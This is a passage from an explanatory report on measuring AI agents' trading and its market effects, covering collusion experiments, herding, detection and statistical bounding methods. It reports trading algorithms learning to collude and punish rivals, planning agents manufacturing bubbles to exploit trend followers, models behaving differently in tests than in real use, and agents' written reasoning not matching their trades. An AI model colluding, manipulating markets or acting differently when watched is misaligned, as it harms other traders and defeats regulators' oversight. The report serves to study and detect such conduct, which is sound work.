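The January version used outages to test whether ChatGPT caused the higher returns. The gain in risk-adjusted returns was 64–80% smaller in quarters with many outages. However, the sample ended in June 2023 and seems to have contained only one such quarter after ChatGPT's release, so anything else unusual about early 2023 could have produced the result.

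In data through September 2024, the effect was significant for raw returns and after the simplest risk adjustment, but not after the two more thorough adjustments. Sheng and colleagues now call this "weak evidence", and about 80% of the funds they surveyed notice no impact from outages. This is unsurprising, since losing ChatGPT for two hours should hardly affect a position that a fund holds for months.

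The gain may not last either. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) identified AI hedge funds from regulatory disclosures, hiring data and strategy descriptions. These funds beat other hedge funds in the early years, but their advantage shrank over time, even among early adopters. The study covers AI investing since the early 2010s, so it does not contradict a temporary gain from ChatGPT, but it suggests that the 2–4% is a poor guide to what adopters earn now.

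### Traders that neither method detects

A fund could train its own model on shipping data and run it on its own computers. A ChatGPT outage would not affect its trading. Its purchases would have little to do with what managers say on earnings calls, so the 14 scores would explain no more of them than random numbers. Both methods would classify the fund as not using AI.

Few funds may train or adapt their own generative models, but the profits of those that do are probably not typical. About 15% of the funds in Sheng and colleagues' survey had done so, which takes money and expertise. Hedge funds that had hired AI specialists before ChatGPT's release gained far more from relying on AI than others did.

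A backup provider costs less than training a model and hides an agent from outage studies just as well. ChatGPT had 42 outages between the start of 2023 and March 2024, and 13 of them lasted more than an hour. An operator that makes $5,000 a day from an agent has good reason to pay for a second provider, while an investor who occasionally asks a chatbot about a share does not. Operators can also have the model prepare the day's trades before the market opens, as Ethereum traders do with their code.

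The portfolio method has a similar limitation. It can only detect AI use that resembles the output of a general model reading public documents, which every rival can obtain. Each trader earns far less from an edge that many share, so an operator with a large and lasting profit is likely to rely on other data or a different model. The more its signals differ from ChatGPT's, the lower its measured reliance on AI will be.

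## How AI traders affect prices, and how collusion is detected

Even an exact count of AI agents' trades would be a poor measure of their effect on other people. Take the share from the earlier example, which is worth $51 while the market expects $50. In Kyle's model, ten competing agents who know this buy a total of about 31,600 shares, raise the expected price to $50.91 and make $2,875. Two agents who act as one buy only 10,000 shares, raise the expected price to $50.50 and make $5,000. The pair trades less than a third as much but takes 74% more from noise traders and leaves the price further from the true value.

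A regulator who tracked only volume would conclude that agents mattered less in the second case. Measuring their effect requires knowing whether the agents compete with each other and whether they tend to make the same trades at the same time.

### Collusion with and without an agreement

Economists often define collusion by how rivals would react to a change in behavior. Suppose two sellers charge $1.81, well above the competitive price, and one cuts to $1.63 to win customers. If the other cuts its price in response, the first seller's gain disappears, and the threat of this punishment keeps both prices high. Informed traders can collude in a similar way by each trading less than their information justifies. If one cheats by placing a larger order, the others punish it by trading aggressively too, which moves the price close to the true value and leaves little profit for anyone.

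Enforcers usually look for an agreement to collude. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers collusion in financial markets, and enforcement focuses on communication or evidence of shared intent, on the reasoning that people find it hard to sustain collusion without talking. Two programs that each learn from their own profits might collude without exchanging a message, and their operators might not know.

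Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, argues that this is not collusion because collusion requires a secret agreement. That is a fair point about the ordinary meaning of the word, and it matters for deciding whom to punish, but the noise traders in the example lose the same $5,000 with or without an agreement.

Much of the current research builds on a 2020 article by Emilio Calvano and three colleagues, who let simple learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market with two firms. The algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish price cuts. Tran and Yu (2026) ran such algorithms in the same pricing game in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, and prices settled 73% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. When one firm cut its price, the other cut by 1.3 times as much in the next period, and the first firm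 lost money by cutting.

### A simulated market with learning traders

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, moved the experiment to a financial market. Their traders use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each algorithm keeps a table with a row for every situation, or state, and a column for every order size. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from placing that order in that state. After each trade, the algorithm updates one cell:

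New estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + ρ × best estimate in the next state)

α sets how much weight the latest experience gets, and ρ sets how much future profits count. Dou and colleagues mostly used 0.01 for α and 0.95 for ρ. If the old estimate is 1,000, the trade makes 60 and the best estimate in the next state is also 1,000, the latest experience gives a value of 60 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 1,010. The new estimate is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,010 = 1,000.1, so a single trade changes the table very little.

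The algorithm usually picks the order with the highest estimate, but sometimes it picks at random to learn about the alternatives. Random choices are frequent at first and gradually disappear. The state consists of last period's price, last period's true value and the current true value. The grid that Dou and colleagues used has 3,100 states and 15 order sizes, or 46,500 cells.

Each period has a new asset that expires when the period ends, like an option on its last day. In the basic set-up, two algorithms know what the asset is worth and trade alongside noise traders and a market maker, as in Kyle's model. Dou and colleagues add a group of investors who ignore news, buying when the price is below its usual level and selling when it is above. These could be people who trade on price charts, so this report calls them chart traders. They take the other side of the informed algorithms' orders.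 When there are many chart traders, the market maker cares less about setting an accurate price and more about avoiding a large position.

The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody programmed them to cooperate. In a wide range of markets, they still earned more than traders who compete with each other would, especially when there was very little or a great deal of noise trading.

### Punishment when the market is quiet

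With little noise trading and many chart traders, the price shows roughly how aggressively the algorithms traded in the last period. Early on, while all the algorithms experiment at random, large orders earn the most, so every algorithm starts out aggressive. Once they all trade aggressively, profits fall, and so does the estimated value of large orders. Eventually, small orders have the higher estimated value after a modest price movement. The algorithms then keep choosing small orders, which keeps price movements modest and profits high. After a large price movement, large orders still have the highest estimated value, so the algorithms return to aggressive trading for a while.

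The result works like a threat, although no algorithm reasons about its rivals. Dou and colleagues tested this by adding an unexpected burst of noise trading to markets where the algorithms had settled down. A burst of about 0.25% of an algorithm's average order had no effect on later trading. Bursts of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led to similarly aggressive trading in the next period. This punishment lasted about two periods. When Dou and colleagues hid the last price from the algorithms, the extra profit disappeared.

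### Learned timidity when it is noisy

When there is a lot of noise trading, algorithms can infer little from the price about what their rivals did, so punishment cannot work. They still end up trading too little because of a flaw in how they learn.

In the $50 example, every 10,000 shares bought raise the price by 50 cents. Suppose a lone agent buys 15,000 shares while noise traders buy 10,000. The price goes to $51.25, and the agent loses $3,750. If noise traders sell 10,000 instead, the price is $50.25 and the agent makes $11,250. On average it makes $3,750, the same as with a cautious order of 5,000 shares. But in a Q-learning algorithm, only errors that favour caution persist. If the algorithm suffers the loss first, it may give the large order a very low estimated value and avoid it from then on, so the estimate never recovers. If it makes the gain first, it repeats the large order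 until the estimate falls to a realistic level.

Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity" and the punishment mechanism "artificial intelligence". They tested the difference by forcing one algorithm to trade more aggressively for a single period. In the quiet market, both algorithms traded aggressively in the next period and were worse off for it. In the noisy market, the other algorithm did not react, and the one that deviated earned more.

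Under the definition that requires punishment, the noisy market has no collusion. Dou and colleagues use a broader definition, which requires only that traders earn more than they would in competition and that each could gain at the others' expense by deviating. The choice of definition matters for remedies because regulators who limited how much an algorithm could remember might prevent punishment but make the learning flaw worse.

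### What the other traders lose

The two algorithms earned almost the same profits in three of the markets, but the losers were different. The amounts are in the simulation's own units.

| Noise trading | Why the algorithms hold back | Profit of each algorithm | Chart traders | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Punishment | 54 | −108 | About 0 |
| High | Learned timidity | 54 | −88 | −20 |
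| Very high | Learned timidity | 54.5 | +16 | −125 |

An outsider who knew only the algorithms' profits therefore could not tell why they were high or who was losing the money. Market makers roughly broke even in all three cases.

Prices also became less accurate and markets less liquid, so it was harder to trade without moving the price. In the low-noise market, the algorithms earned about 10% more than two competing traders would have. The effect on prices was probably larger. Two competing traders would close two-thirds of the gap between the usual price and the true value, and a perfect cartel would close half. A 10% gain in profit implies that the algorithms closed about 58%. By trading about an eighth less than competing traders, they would have left a pricing error about a quarter larger.

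More algorithms generally meant less collusion. When Dou and colleagues raised the number from two to nine, the extra profits shrank in noisy markets. In quiet markets, they shrank once there were at least four algorithms. The number of agents competing for the same kind of trade may therefore be a better indicator of the risk of collusion than their combined trading volume.

### Algorithms that create bubbles

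Basic Q-learning reacts to past results. In follow-up work, Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave the algorithms a planning module that lets them estimate how a trade now will affect their opportunities later. Dou (2026) reports in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* that such algorithms discover a form of market manipulation without communicating.

The scheme depends on trend followers, who buy because the price has risen. When an asset's value goes up, the algorithms buy together and push the price well above the new value. The trend followers buy too, which pushes it further. The algorithms then sell to them, and the price falls back. The same scheme works in reverse after bad news.

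Creating a bubble together is harder to coordinate than holding back. Once the bubble is large, each algorithm would gain by selling before the others, and if no bubble forms, the algorithms have little way to punish those that didn't help. Dou finds that they still learn to create bubbles when trend following is strong. Their effect on prices would then come from a brief episode of heavy trading in one direction and then the other, which a monthly average could easily hide.

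### Would it happen on a real exchange?

Goldstein argues that these experiments transfer to real markets better than experiments on people do. People may behave differently in a laboratory than in a real market, but algorithms "do not know the difference between the two". That is true of Q-learning, which has no information about which setting it is in, but it may not be true of newer systems. In the speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) mentions evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use.

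For Q-learning, the more serious question is whether the simulated market resembles a real one. The algorithms needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. A US trading day has 23,400 seconds, so an algorithm that trades once a second would need between about three and a half and 8,500 years. At one trade per millisecond, it would need between less than a day and more than eight years. The market would have to stay the same throughout.

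Dou and colleagues reply that firms train their algorithms in simulated markets first, as makers of self-driving cars do. This solves the problem of time, but in the experiments the algorithms learned alongside the rivals they later faced. Two real firms would each train against their own simulation of the other, so neither algorithm would necessarily learn how to respond to the other's real behaviour.

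The algorithms were also simple and alike. Dou and colleagues found collusion across a broad range of settings, and they also tested algorithms that learned at different speeds. An earlier version of the paper, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023), makes a more cautious claim about the learning flaw, which produces extra profits "as long as the algorithms are equally naive". A trader in the noisy market can gain by trading more, so a firm with a better algorithm would do so and take profits from the timid firms. In Tran and Yu's version of Kyle's market, a trader that deviated gained 23% of a period's competitive profit and drew no reaction. The flaw disappeared when the algorithms also updated their estimates for orders they had not placed.

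The two mechanisms therefore seem to differ in how likely they are outside the laboratory. Learned timidity arises easily but gives every firm a reason to improve its software. Punishment is stable once it exists, but AI traders need few rivals, a quiet market and a very long time to learn it.

More advanced algorithms can also harm each other without colluding. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, used deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, in a market fitted to data on ten US stocks. The traders could not observe anything that depended on earlier trades, which ruled out collusion. They made prices more accurate and markets more liquid, but by less than perfectly rational traders would have. Each trader's experiments added noise to the prices the others were learning from, and the shortfall grew with the number of AI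 traders. As competition intensified, the AI traders increased their positions too much, whereas colluding traders hold back. Inaccurate prices in a market full of AI traders are therefore not enough to show collusion.

### Do language models collude?

Language models do not need millions of trades to learn to collude, as Q-learning algorithms do, because they have been trained on text about cartels. Several experiments have found that they can reach prices above the competitive level. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers colluded significantly more when they could message each other, and sooner when pressed to make more profit. Mixing different models in a group did not always reduce collusion.

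Tran and Yu tested directly whether agents would punish a rival for cheating, because high prices alone do not prove that they would. They copied a running market, including every agent's memory and all future random draws, and forced one agent in the copy to cheat for one period. Any later difference in its rival's behavior between the two markets came from the cheating, apart from small variations in how the models ran. They ran the test on Q-learning algorithms, small language models trained by reinforcement learning, and 13 language models that acted on written instructions alone.

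None of the language models that traded in Kyle's market punished a rival unless Tran and Yu told it to. Some appeared to collude because they didn't adjust their orders to how busy the market was. Suppose two agents always buy 5,000 shares each when a share is underpriced by a dollar. If noise traders' typical order is 10,000 shares, competing agents would buy about 7,070 each and cartel members about 5,300, so the pair buys even less than a cartel would. If the typical order is 5,000 shares, competing agents would buy about 3,540 each, so the same pair buys more than competitors would. Someone who measured the pair only on a busy day could therefore wrongly conclude that they were colluding.

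In the pricing game, GPT-5.2, which had no special training, matched a rival's price cut in full but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Tran and Yu trained one small model against a rival that always copied its last price, and the model learned to keep its price high. They trained another against a rival that kept undercutting, and it learned to match every cut. When each model then played against a copy of itself, prices looked the same in both pairs, and both made about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But undercutting would have gone unpunished in the first pair, while in the second a 10% cut lost money in four of nine training runs.

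The models' writing was a poor guide to their trading, so a regulator who could read every agent's reasoning would still have to look at its trades. GPT-5.2 wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and other models did so in up to 16%, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. When one model's traders could send a message each period, about 80% of the messages proposed acting together, yet no trader threatened another or reacted to cheating. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which the model whose written reasoning best matched its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level.

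Most of the models Tran and Yu tested were small, and OpenAI and others have since released much stronger models than GPT-5.2. The only model that punished was also among the most capable, so the results give little reassurance about newer agents.

### Petrol stations that changed their habits

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which must report every price change to the competition authority. No public record shows which stations use pricing software that learns, which became widely available in Germany in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu used the prices alone to infer which stations had adopted it.

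The researchers looked for sudden and lasting changes in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a nearby rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed at about the same time. They then compared margins, the gap between the pump price and the wholesale cost. Stations may adopt software because they expect margins to change, so the comparison relied on how widely each station's brand had adopted it, which depends mostly on head office.

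In the 2020 working paper, margins rose by an average of 9% at adopting stations with competitors nearby and did not rise at those without. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted, but rose by 28% if both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted. The version published in 2024 reports the same pattern, with higher margins only where all the stations in a small market had adopted.

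If the software had only helped stations understand their customers, a station with no competitors should have gained too. The year's delay fits algorithms that gradually learn not to undercut each other, but it does not prove that they punish price cuts. Tran and Yu's identical-looking pairs show why margins cannot establish whether they do. Fast software that follows rivals' prices by a fixed rule can also raise prices, because a station has little to gain from a cut that its rival will match within minutes.

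To repeat the study in a securities market, researchers would need to follow each trader's orders over time, using account records or blockchain wallets. They would also need a visible change in behaviour, which was easier to find at petrol stations because software often replaced a person. A trading firm that replaces fixed rules with a learned model already trades fast, so its behaviour might barely change. For market makers, researchers could measure the spread instead of the margin. Informed traders do not set prices, so researchers would have to compare how much of the eventual price change came before the news. The comparison works best when some markets have only one or two participants, as might be true of market making in small shares or new crypto tokens.

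### Statistical screens

A screen is a search for patterns that competition would be unlikely to produce, such as unusually stable prices. When a cartel that sold frozen fish to the US military collapsed in the late 1980s, the average price fell by 16% and the standard deviation of prices more than tripled, according to a 2006 study by Rosa Abrantes-Metz and colleagues. Cartel members adjust their prices less when costs change because they avoid anything that might look like cheating.

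Screening price data for signs of collusion has already worked on a stock market. In the early 1990s, US share prices moved in eighths of a dollar. William Christie and Paul Schultz found in 1994 that market makers almost never quoted odd eighths, such as $20⅛, for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares, so the spread on those shares was almost always at least a quarter of a dollar. Soon after newspapers reported the finding, market makers in several large companies' shares began to use odd eighths, and spreads narrowed. The Justice Department later found recordings of dealers pressing others to avoid odd eighths.

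Christie and Schultz's method does not require knowing who posted a quote or how they chose it, so it could also catch AI agents. But recorded calls were needed to turn the suspicious pattern into a legal case, and algorithms that had learned a convention separately would leave no such recordings.

The experiments suggest that informed trading algorithms that punish should trade cautiously after ordinary price movements and aggressively once a movement exceeds some threshold. The increase in aggression should be about the same however far the movement exceeds the threshold. A regulator with account-level data could test for this. Public data would be much less useful, because other traders also become more active after big movements. Learned timidity would be harder to detect, because the market would look like one in which few people have information.

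### Auditing a single algorithm

In 2024 Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang proposed a test for collusion that needs neither a confession nor the algorithm's code. It checks whether a seller's prices are what a good learner would have chosen in a competitive market. The test measures regret, which is how much more the seller could have earned by consistently replacing the prices it charged with better ones while everyone else behaved as they did. A competitor that learns well should end up with little regret, while a cartel member has a lot because it could have profited by undercutting the others.

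In the $50 example, suppose market makers expect two competing traders, but the two collude. Each buys about 5,300 shares when the share is worth $51, and makes about $2,650. Either one could have bought 7,950 and made $2,980, a regret of about $330 per trade. The result of any one trade depends heavily on noise traders, but after about 57 such trades, the average gain from the larger order would be twice its margin of statistical error.

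The test would detect both mechanisms that Dou and colleagues found, since in each case a larger order would have earned more in the short run. It would also flag some innocent traders. For example, a fund that buys less than it profitably could because of a risk limit would appear to have regret. The test could miss a bubble of the kind that planning algorithms create, because each trade might look sensible given what the other traders were doing.

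The main obstacle to detecting collusion in securities markets is knowing what would have happened with a different order. A seller can learn how its customers respond to different prices by varying its own, and Hartline and colleagues show how an honest algorithm can record enough data to pass an audit. An auditor of trading algorithms would need each algorithm's orders, the information it had at the time and a reliable estimate of price impact. Regulators have records of the orders, but the information is what operators most want to keep secret. Tran and Yu's test is more demanding because it requires copies of both the agent and the market. If nobody can copy the agent, they suggest letting regulators run it in a replica of the market, or comparing similar markets.

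### When agents make the same trade

Agents can also move prices together without holding back or punishing anyone. Suppose 20 agents each trade 10,000 shares after a piece of news. If each is equally likely to buy or sell, independently of the others, the typical difference between purchases and sales is about 45,000 shares. If the correlation between any two agents' trades is 0.2, the typical difference is about 98,000. If all 20 use the same model and reach the same conclusion, the difference is 200,000. The agents' volume is 200,000 shares in each case.

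Economists call this herding, and it is harmless or even useful when the shared conclusion is right. In Kyle's model, ten agents with the same correct information bring the price close to the true value. But if ten agents misread the same announcement and wrongly believe that a $50 share is worth $51, market makers will treat their orders as informed, and the expected price will rise to $50.91. A single mistaken agent would raise it only to $50.50. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly argues that a market that copes well with random errors may not cope with correlated ones.

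In April 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee published a letter from Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England rejecting the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the Bank was running simulations that would focus on herding. In a speech on 30 June, Breeden warned that agents that respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress, especially if their goals drift from the original ones. She added that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

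In 2025, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had raised the more troubling possibility that trading models might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. The bubbles that planning algorithms created in simulation are an example of how that could start.

The simulations are part of *Project Logos* (2026), which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, runs with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project compares language models that manage portfolios with managers that follow fixed rules, under the same conditions. It aims to find what makes the models' decisions more or less alike, how their trading amplifies shocks under stress and which interventions help. Breeden suggested that such work could also test market-wide limits that would halt trading if faulty models caused a crash. The project was still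 under way in June 2026.

How alike AI traders behave may depend as much on their instructions as on the model they use. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) found that language models in a simulated stock market consistently followed the strategies he gave them. A hundred firms using one model with different strategies might therefore trade less alike than ten firms using different models to follow the same trend.

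A simulation can show how strongly agents herd when they share a model, but not how many real agents share one. Regulators could measure herding from account records by checking how often accounts trade in the same direction at the same time. Because people herd too, regulators would also need to know which model each account relies on. They could then test whether accounts that share a model trade more alike than accounts that merely react to the same news. The labels regulators now collect do not include the model.

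## Putting limits on what no method sees

Every estimate of AI trading misses some agents and mistakenly counts some other traders. Researchers usually cannot remove these errors, but they can often work out how large the errors might be. This gives a range instead of a single figure, and the range can be narrow enough to be useful.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Suppose a detector flags a share *q* of trading volume. Its sensitivity, *s*, is the fraction of AI trading that it flags, and its false-positive rate, *f*, is the fraction of other trading that it wrongly flags. If AI agents' true share is *p*, then *q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), which rearranges to:

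*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and it can also be applied to a detector of AI trading. Suppose a detector flags 20% of volume and has a false-positive rate of 5%. If it catches 80% of AI trading (its sensitivity), the true share is (20 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 20%, because the false positives and the misses happen to cancel. If operators disguise their orders and sensitivity falls to 40%, the same flagged volume implies a true share of 43%. If a researcher knows only that sensitivity lies between 30% and 90%, and the false-positive rate is still 5%, the true share is between about 18% and 60%.

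Some values of sensitivity are impossible, however. In this example, a sensitivity below 20% (but above the false-positive rate) would mean that AI agents account for more than 100% of volume. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, recommend discarding such impossible combinations. They also note that the formula fails when *s* equals *f*, because the detector then flags AI trading no more often than other trading.

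False positives matter most when agents are rare. If a detector with 80% sensitivity flags 6% of volume, a false-positive rate of 4% implies a true share of 2.6%, and a rate of 6% implies zero. Edwards and colleagues describe a sample of 225 pregnant women in which 12, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. Correcting for test errors lowers this to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. Most of the uncertainty arises because the false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 people known not to have HIV. Measuring a small share of AI trading therefore requires a large sample of traders known not to use it.

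Sensitivity is harder to measure because it depends on how hard operators try to hide. A regulator could test a detector on firms that admit to using learned models, but those firms' agents are probably easier to spot than hidden ones. The measured sensitivity would then be too high and the corrected share too low. If the 80% sensitivity came from such firms, the 20% corrected share would be a minimum, provided the false-positive rate was right.

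A detector that flags nothing gives no such minimum, since it may be unable to recognise the agents. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of software that checks AI agents carrying out transactions, reports one batch in which the checker flagged nothing, so no correction could recover the true error rate.

### Assumptions that narrow a range

Economists call the general approach partial identification. Charles Manski, who developed much of it, prefers a range based on believable assumptions to an exact figure based on doubtful ones.

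Suppose a regulator has reliable answers from firms that do 30% of the trading in a market, and AI agents choose 40% of those firms' trades by value, which is 12% of all trading in the market. AI agents could choose anywhere from none to all of the remaining 70%, so without further assumptions their true share is between 12% and 82%.

Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, faced a much larger gap. By 6 April 2020, only about 0.5% of people in Illinois had taken a test for the virus. But doctors mostly tested people with symptoms or known contacts, so it was reasonable to assume that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested ones. Manski and Molinari also allowed for 10–40% of negative results being wrong, and concluded that between 0.1% and 51.7% of the state's population had caught the virus. This range is very wide, but the assumptions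 cut the upper limit almost in half.

The same assumption would narrow the range for AI trading to 12–40%. It would be reasonable if the regulator had questioned the firms most likely to use AI. If firms had volunteered their answers, the opposite assumption, which gives a range of 40–82%, might be more plausible, because operators with profitable agents tend to stay silent. The data are the same in both cases, so the choice of assumption depends on how the regulator got its answers.

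*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) recommends setting limits on a test's sensitivity rather than on the chance that a positive result is correct. Limits on that chance are harder to defend because it depends on how common the disease is. If AI agents do 20% of trading, 80% of the volume flagged by a detector with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate is AI trading. If they do 1%, the figure falls to about 14%. Assuming how often flags are correct therefore partly assumes the AI share of trading, which is the quantity being estimated.

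Other records can lower the top of a range. AI agents' orders are all automated, so in a market where 45% of volume is automated, a range of 18–60% for their share of volume shrinks to 18–45%. If two ranges don't overlap, at least one of the assumptions behind them must be wrong.

### Counting traders who appear on two lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Researchers use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of a human population from incomplete lists.

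Suppose one list of AI traders has 300 names, a second has 200, and 60 names are on both. The second list contains 60 of the 300 traders on the first, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all AI traders, there would be 200 ÷ 0.2 = 1,000 in total. The lists contain 440 different names, so 560 traders would be on neither.

The two lists for a capture-recapture estimate might come from a regulator's questionnaire and from accounts that stop trading whenever an AI service fails. According to *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap*, the method assumes that the population doesn't change between the two lists, that researchers match names correctly, that the lists are independent and that everyone is equally likely to be found.

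The last two assumptions are doubtful for traders, because those who are careless about one kind of exposure are probably careless about others. The table shows how a larger population with this pattern could produce the same lists.

| | Traders | On the first list | On the second list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 400 | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| Hard to find | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
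| Total | 1,400 | 300 | 200 | 60 |

There are 1,400 traders, but the method still gives 1,000. It would still give 1,000 if another 5,000 traders ran their own models offshore and could never appear on either list.

The estimate can also be too high. If a trader appears under a different account on each list, researchers may count one person as two. If they failed to match 20 of the 60 shared names, the estimate would rise to 1,500.

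A third list helps researchers check whether two lists are related, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends having at least three. But Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show that some untestable assumption about the missing people always remains. In the two-list example, the assumption is about how the odds of being on the second list depend on whether a trader is on the first. If the odds are the same either way, there are 1,000 traders. If they are twice as high for traders on the first list, there are 1,560, and if they are half as high, there are 720. All three assumptions fit the lists perfectly. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues advise against publishing any estimate when nobody can justify one assumption over the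 others.

Even a correct count would not reveal how much the 560 missing traders trade.

### Gains that must equal losses

In futures, options and prediction markets, gains equal losses before fees, so researchers can set a different kind of limit. Hidden winners cannot have made more than total gains minus the gains researchers can attribute to others.

India's market for futures and options on shares is a good example because the regulator has records of every account. *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)* (Patankar and Rath, 2026) adds up profits and losses before costs for the two years to March 2026.

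| Group | Profit or loss, ₹ billion |
|---|---|
| Individuals | −1,701 |
| Firms trading their own money | +904 |
| Foreign funds | +450 |
| Companies and trusts | +142 |
| Mutual funds | +82 |
| Partnerships | +77 |
| Others | +46 |

The trading firms and foreign funds together gained as much as the individuals lost. Accounts that placed at least one algorithmic order during the year made 99% of those profits. This is weak evidence about AI, since one order was enough for an account to be counted and the program that placed it could have followed fixed rules.

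The accounts also put an upper limit on what AI agents run by individuals could have earned. Patankar and Rath have detailed records from 15 brokers that serve about 90% of individual traders. In these records, about 1.1 million people ended the two years ahead, with a combined profit of ₹162 billion after costs. Hidden agents run by individuals at these brokers therefore cannot have earned more than that, and they probably earned much less, since many of the winners must have relied on luck or their own skill.

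Only about 1,900 individuals made more than ₹10 million each, and together they made about a third of the ₹162 billion. Anyone with a hugely profitable agent at one of these brokers would almost certainly be on this list, which is short enough for a regulator to question everyone. Patankar and Rath linked accounts by tax number, so a trader could not stay off the list by opening accounts at several brokers, though using relatives' names might work. A regulator could interview even fewer trading firms, since ten of them made about three quarters of the firms' combined gross profit in the year to March 2026.

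The limit must come from the winners' total gains, not a group's net result. Bloomberg's figure of $131 million for Polymarket's bots, for example, subtracts the losing bots' losses, so the winning bots made more. Gains in one market can also be misleading, because a fund that makes money on options may have bought them as insurance for shares that lost money. Its options gains alone would make it look like a skilled trader.

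The method fails for shares because everyone can gain at once. Suppose the shares on an exchange are worth $10 trillion and rise by 10% in a year. If AI agents made $5 billion by trading well, a researcher would have to separate that from the general rise, and an error of 0.1 percentage points in estimating that rise would be $10 billion.

Gains relative to the market average do cancel out, but to calculate them a regulator would need to know what everyone held as well as what they traded. The accounting is more practical for positions that traders open and close within a day, so it would cover fast agents but not those that hold shares for weeks.

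### How tax authorities use random audits

Random audits are useful because people cannot choose whether to be in the sample. Tax authorities use them to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay. The US Internal Revenue Service audits a random sample of about 13,000 taxpayers a year. According to the Congressional Research Service (2023), the sample includes cheats whom the agency's usual methods would struggle to find, as well as honest taxpayers.

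Auditors also miss things, and correcting for this can nearly double an estimate. In its audit data for individual income tax, the IRS found underreporting worth $145 billion a year. After it adjusted for what its auditors had probably missed, the figure was $278 billion, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). This was the largest part of an estimated total tax gap of $496 billion a year.

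The adjustment relies on differences between auditors. Suppose one auditor finds an average of $1,000 in unpaid tax per return, and the best auditor finds $1,800 on similar returns. The IRS assumes the first auditor missed about $800 per return. *Non-detection multipliers for measuring tax gaps* (2020), from Britain's tax authority, HMRC, notes that even the best auditor may not find everything. HMRC could not use the method because its auditors had each handled too few random cases. For business income on personal tax returns, it instead multiplied what auditors found by 1.9, with a range from 1 to 3.1. These multipliers came from American audits of the late 1970s and early 1980s.

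Small samples and delays add to the uncertainty. TaxWatch's *Not just vape shops* reports that Britain randomly audits about 17 of every 100,000 small companies, compared with around 100 in other countries. According to Tax Policy Associates' *Cash is our preferred method of payment* (2026), HMRC still had no results for the two most recent tax years, so it had to project older ones forward. A two-year delay would be worse for AI trading, because many of the agents would have switched to newer models by then.

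Without random audits, researchers can sometimes learn from the cases that regulators catch. In *How much insider trading happens in stock markets?*, Patel and Putniņš (2021) used 453 US prosecutions to estimate that insider trading occurred in one in five mergers and one in 20 quarterly earnings announcements, and that about 15% of cases led to prosecution.

Their method models the crime and its detection separately. If 3% of mergers lead to a prosecution, insiders might trade before 20% of mergers and face a 15% chance of prosecution, or trade before 5% and face a 60% chance. To tell these apart, researchers look for something that affects detection more than the crime, such as the regulator's budget. If a larger budget doubled prosecutions while insiders behaved as before, the original chance could not have been 60%, because doubling it would exceed 100%. In practice, insiders do respond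 to enforcement, which makes the estimate less certain. The method would not work directly for AI trading because running an agent is legal, so there are no prosecutions to count.

### An audit of trading accounts

A regulator could apply the tax authorities' approach to trading. Suppose it picked 1,000 accounts at random, examined the software behind each and found that 50 used AI agents. It would estimate that 5% of all accounts use them, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points.

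A random sample of traders would be a poor guide to volume. On Kalshi, 0.2% of the election traders did 78.7% of the trading, so a random 1,000 would include about two of them. It would be better to pick 1,000 traded dollars at random, find the account behind each and ask what chose that trade. Traders would then come up in proportion to how much they trade. If AI agents had chosen the trades behind 200 of the 1,000 dollars, their share of volume would be about 20%.

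| Trades audited | Margin of error around 20% |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 points |
| 400 | ±3.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.8 points |

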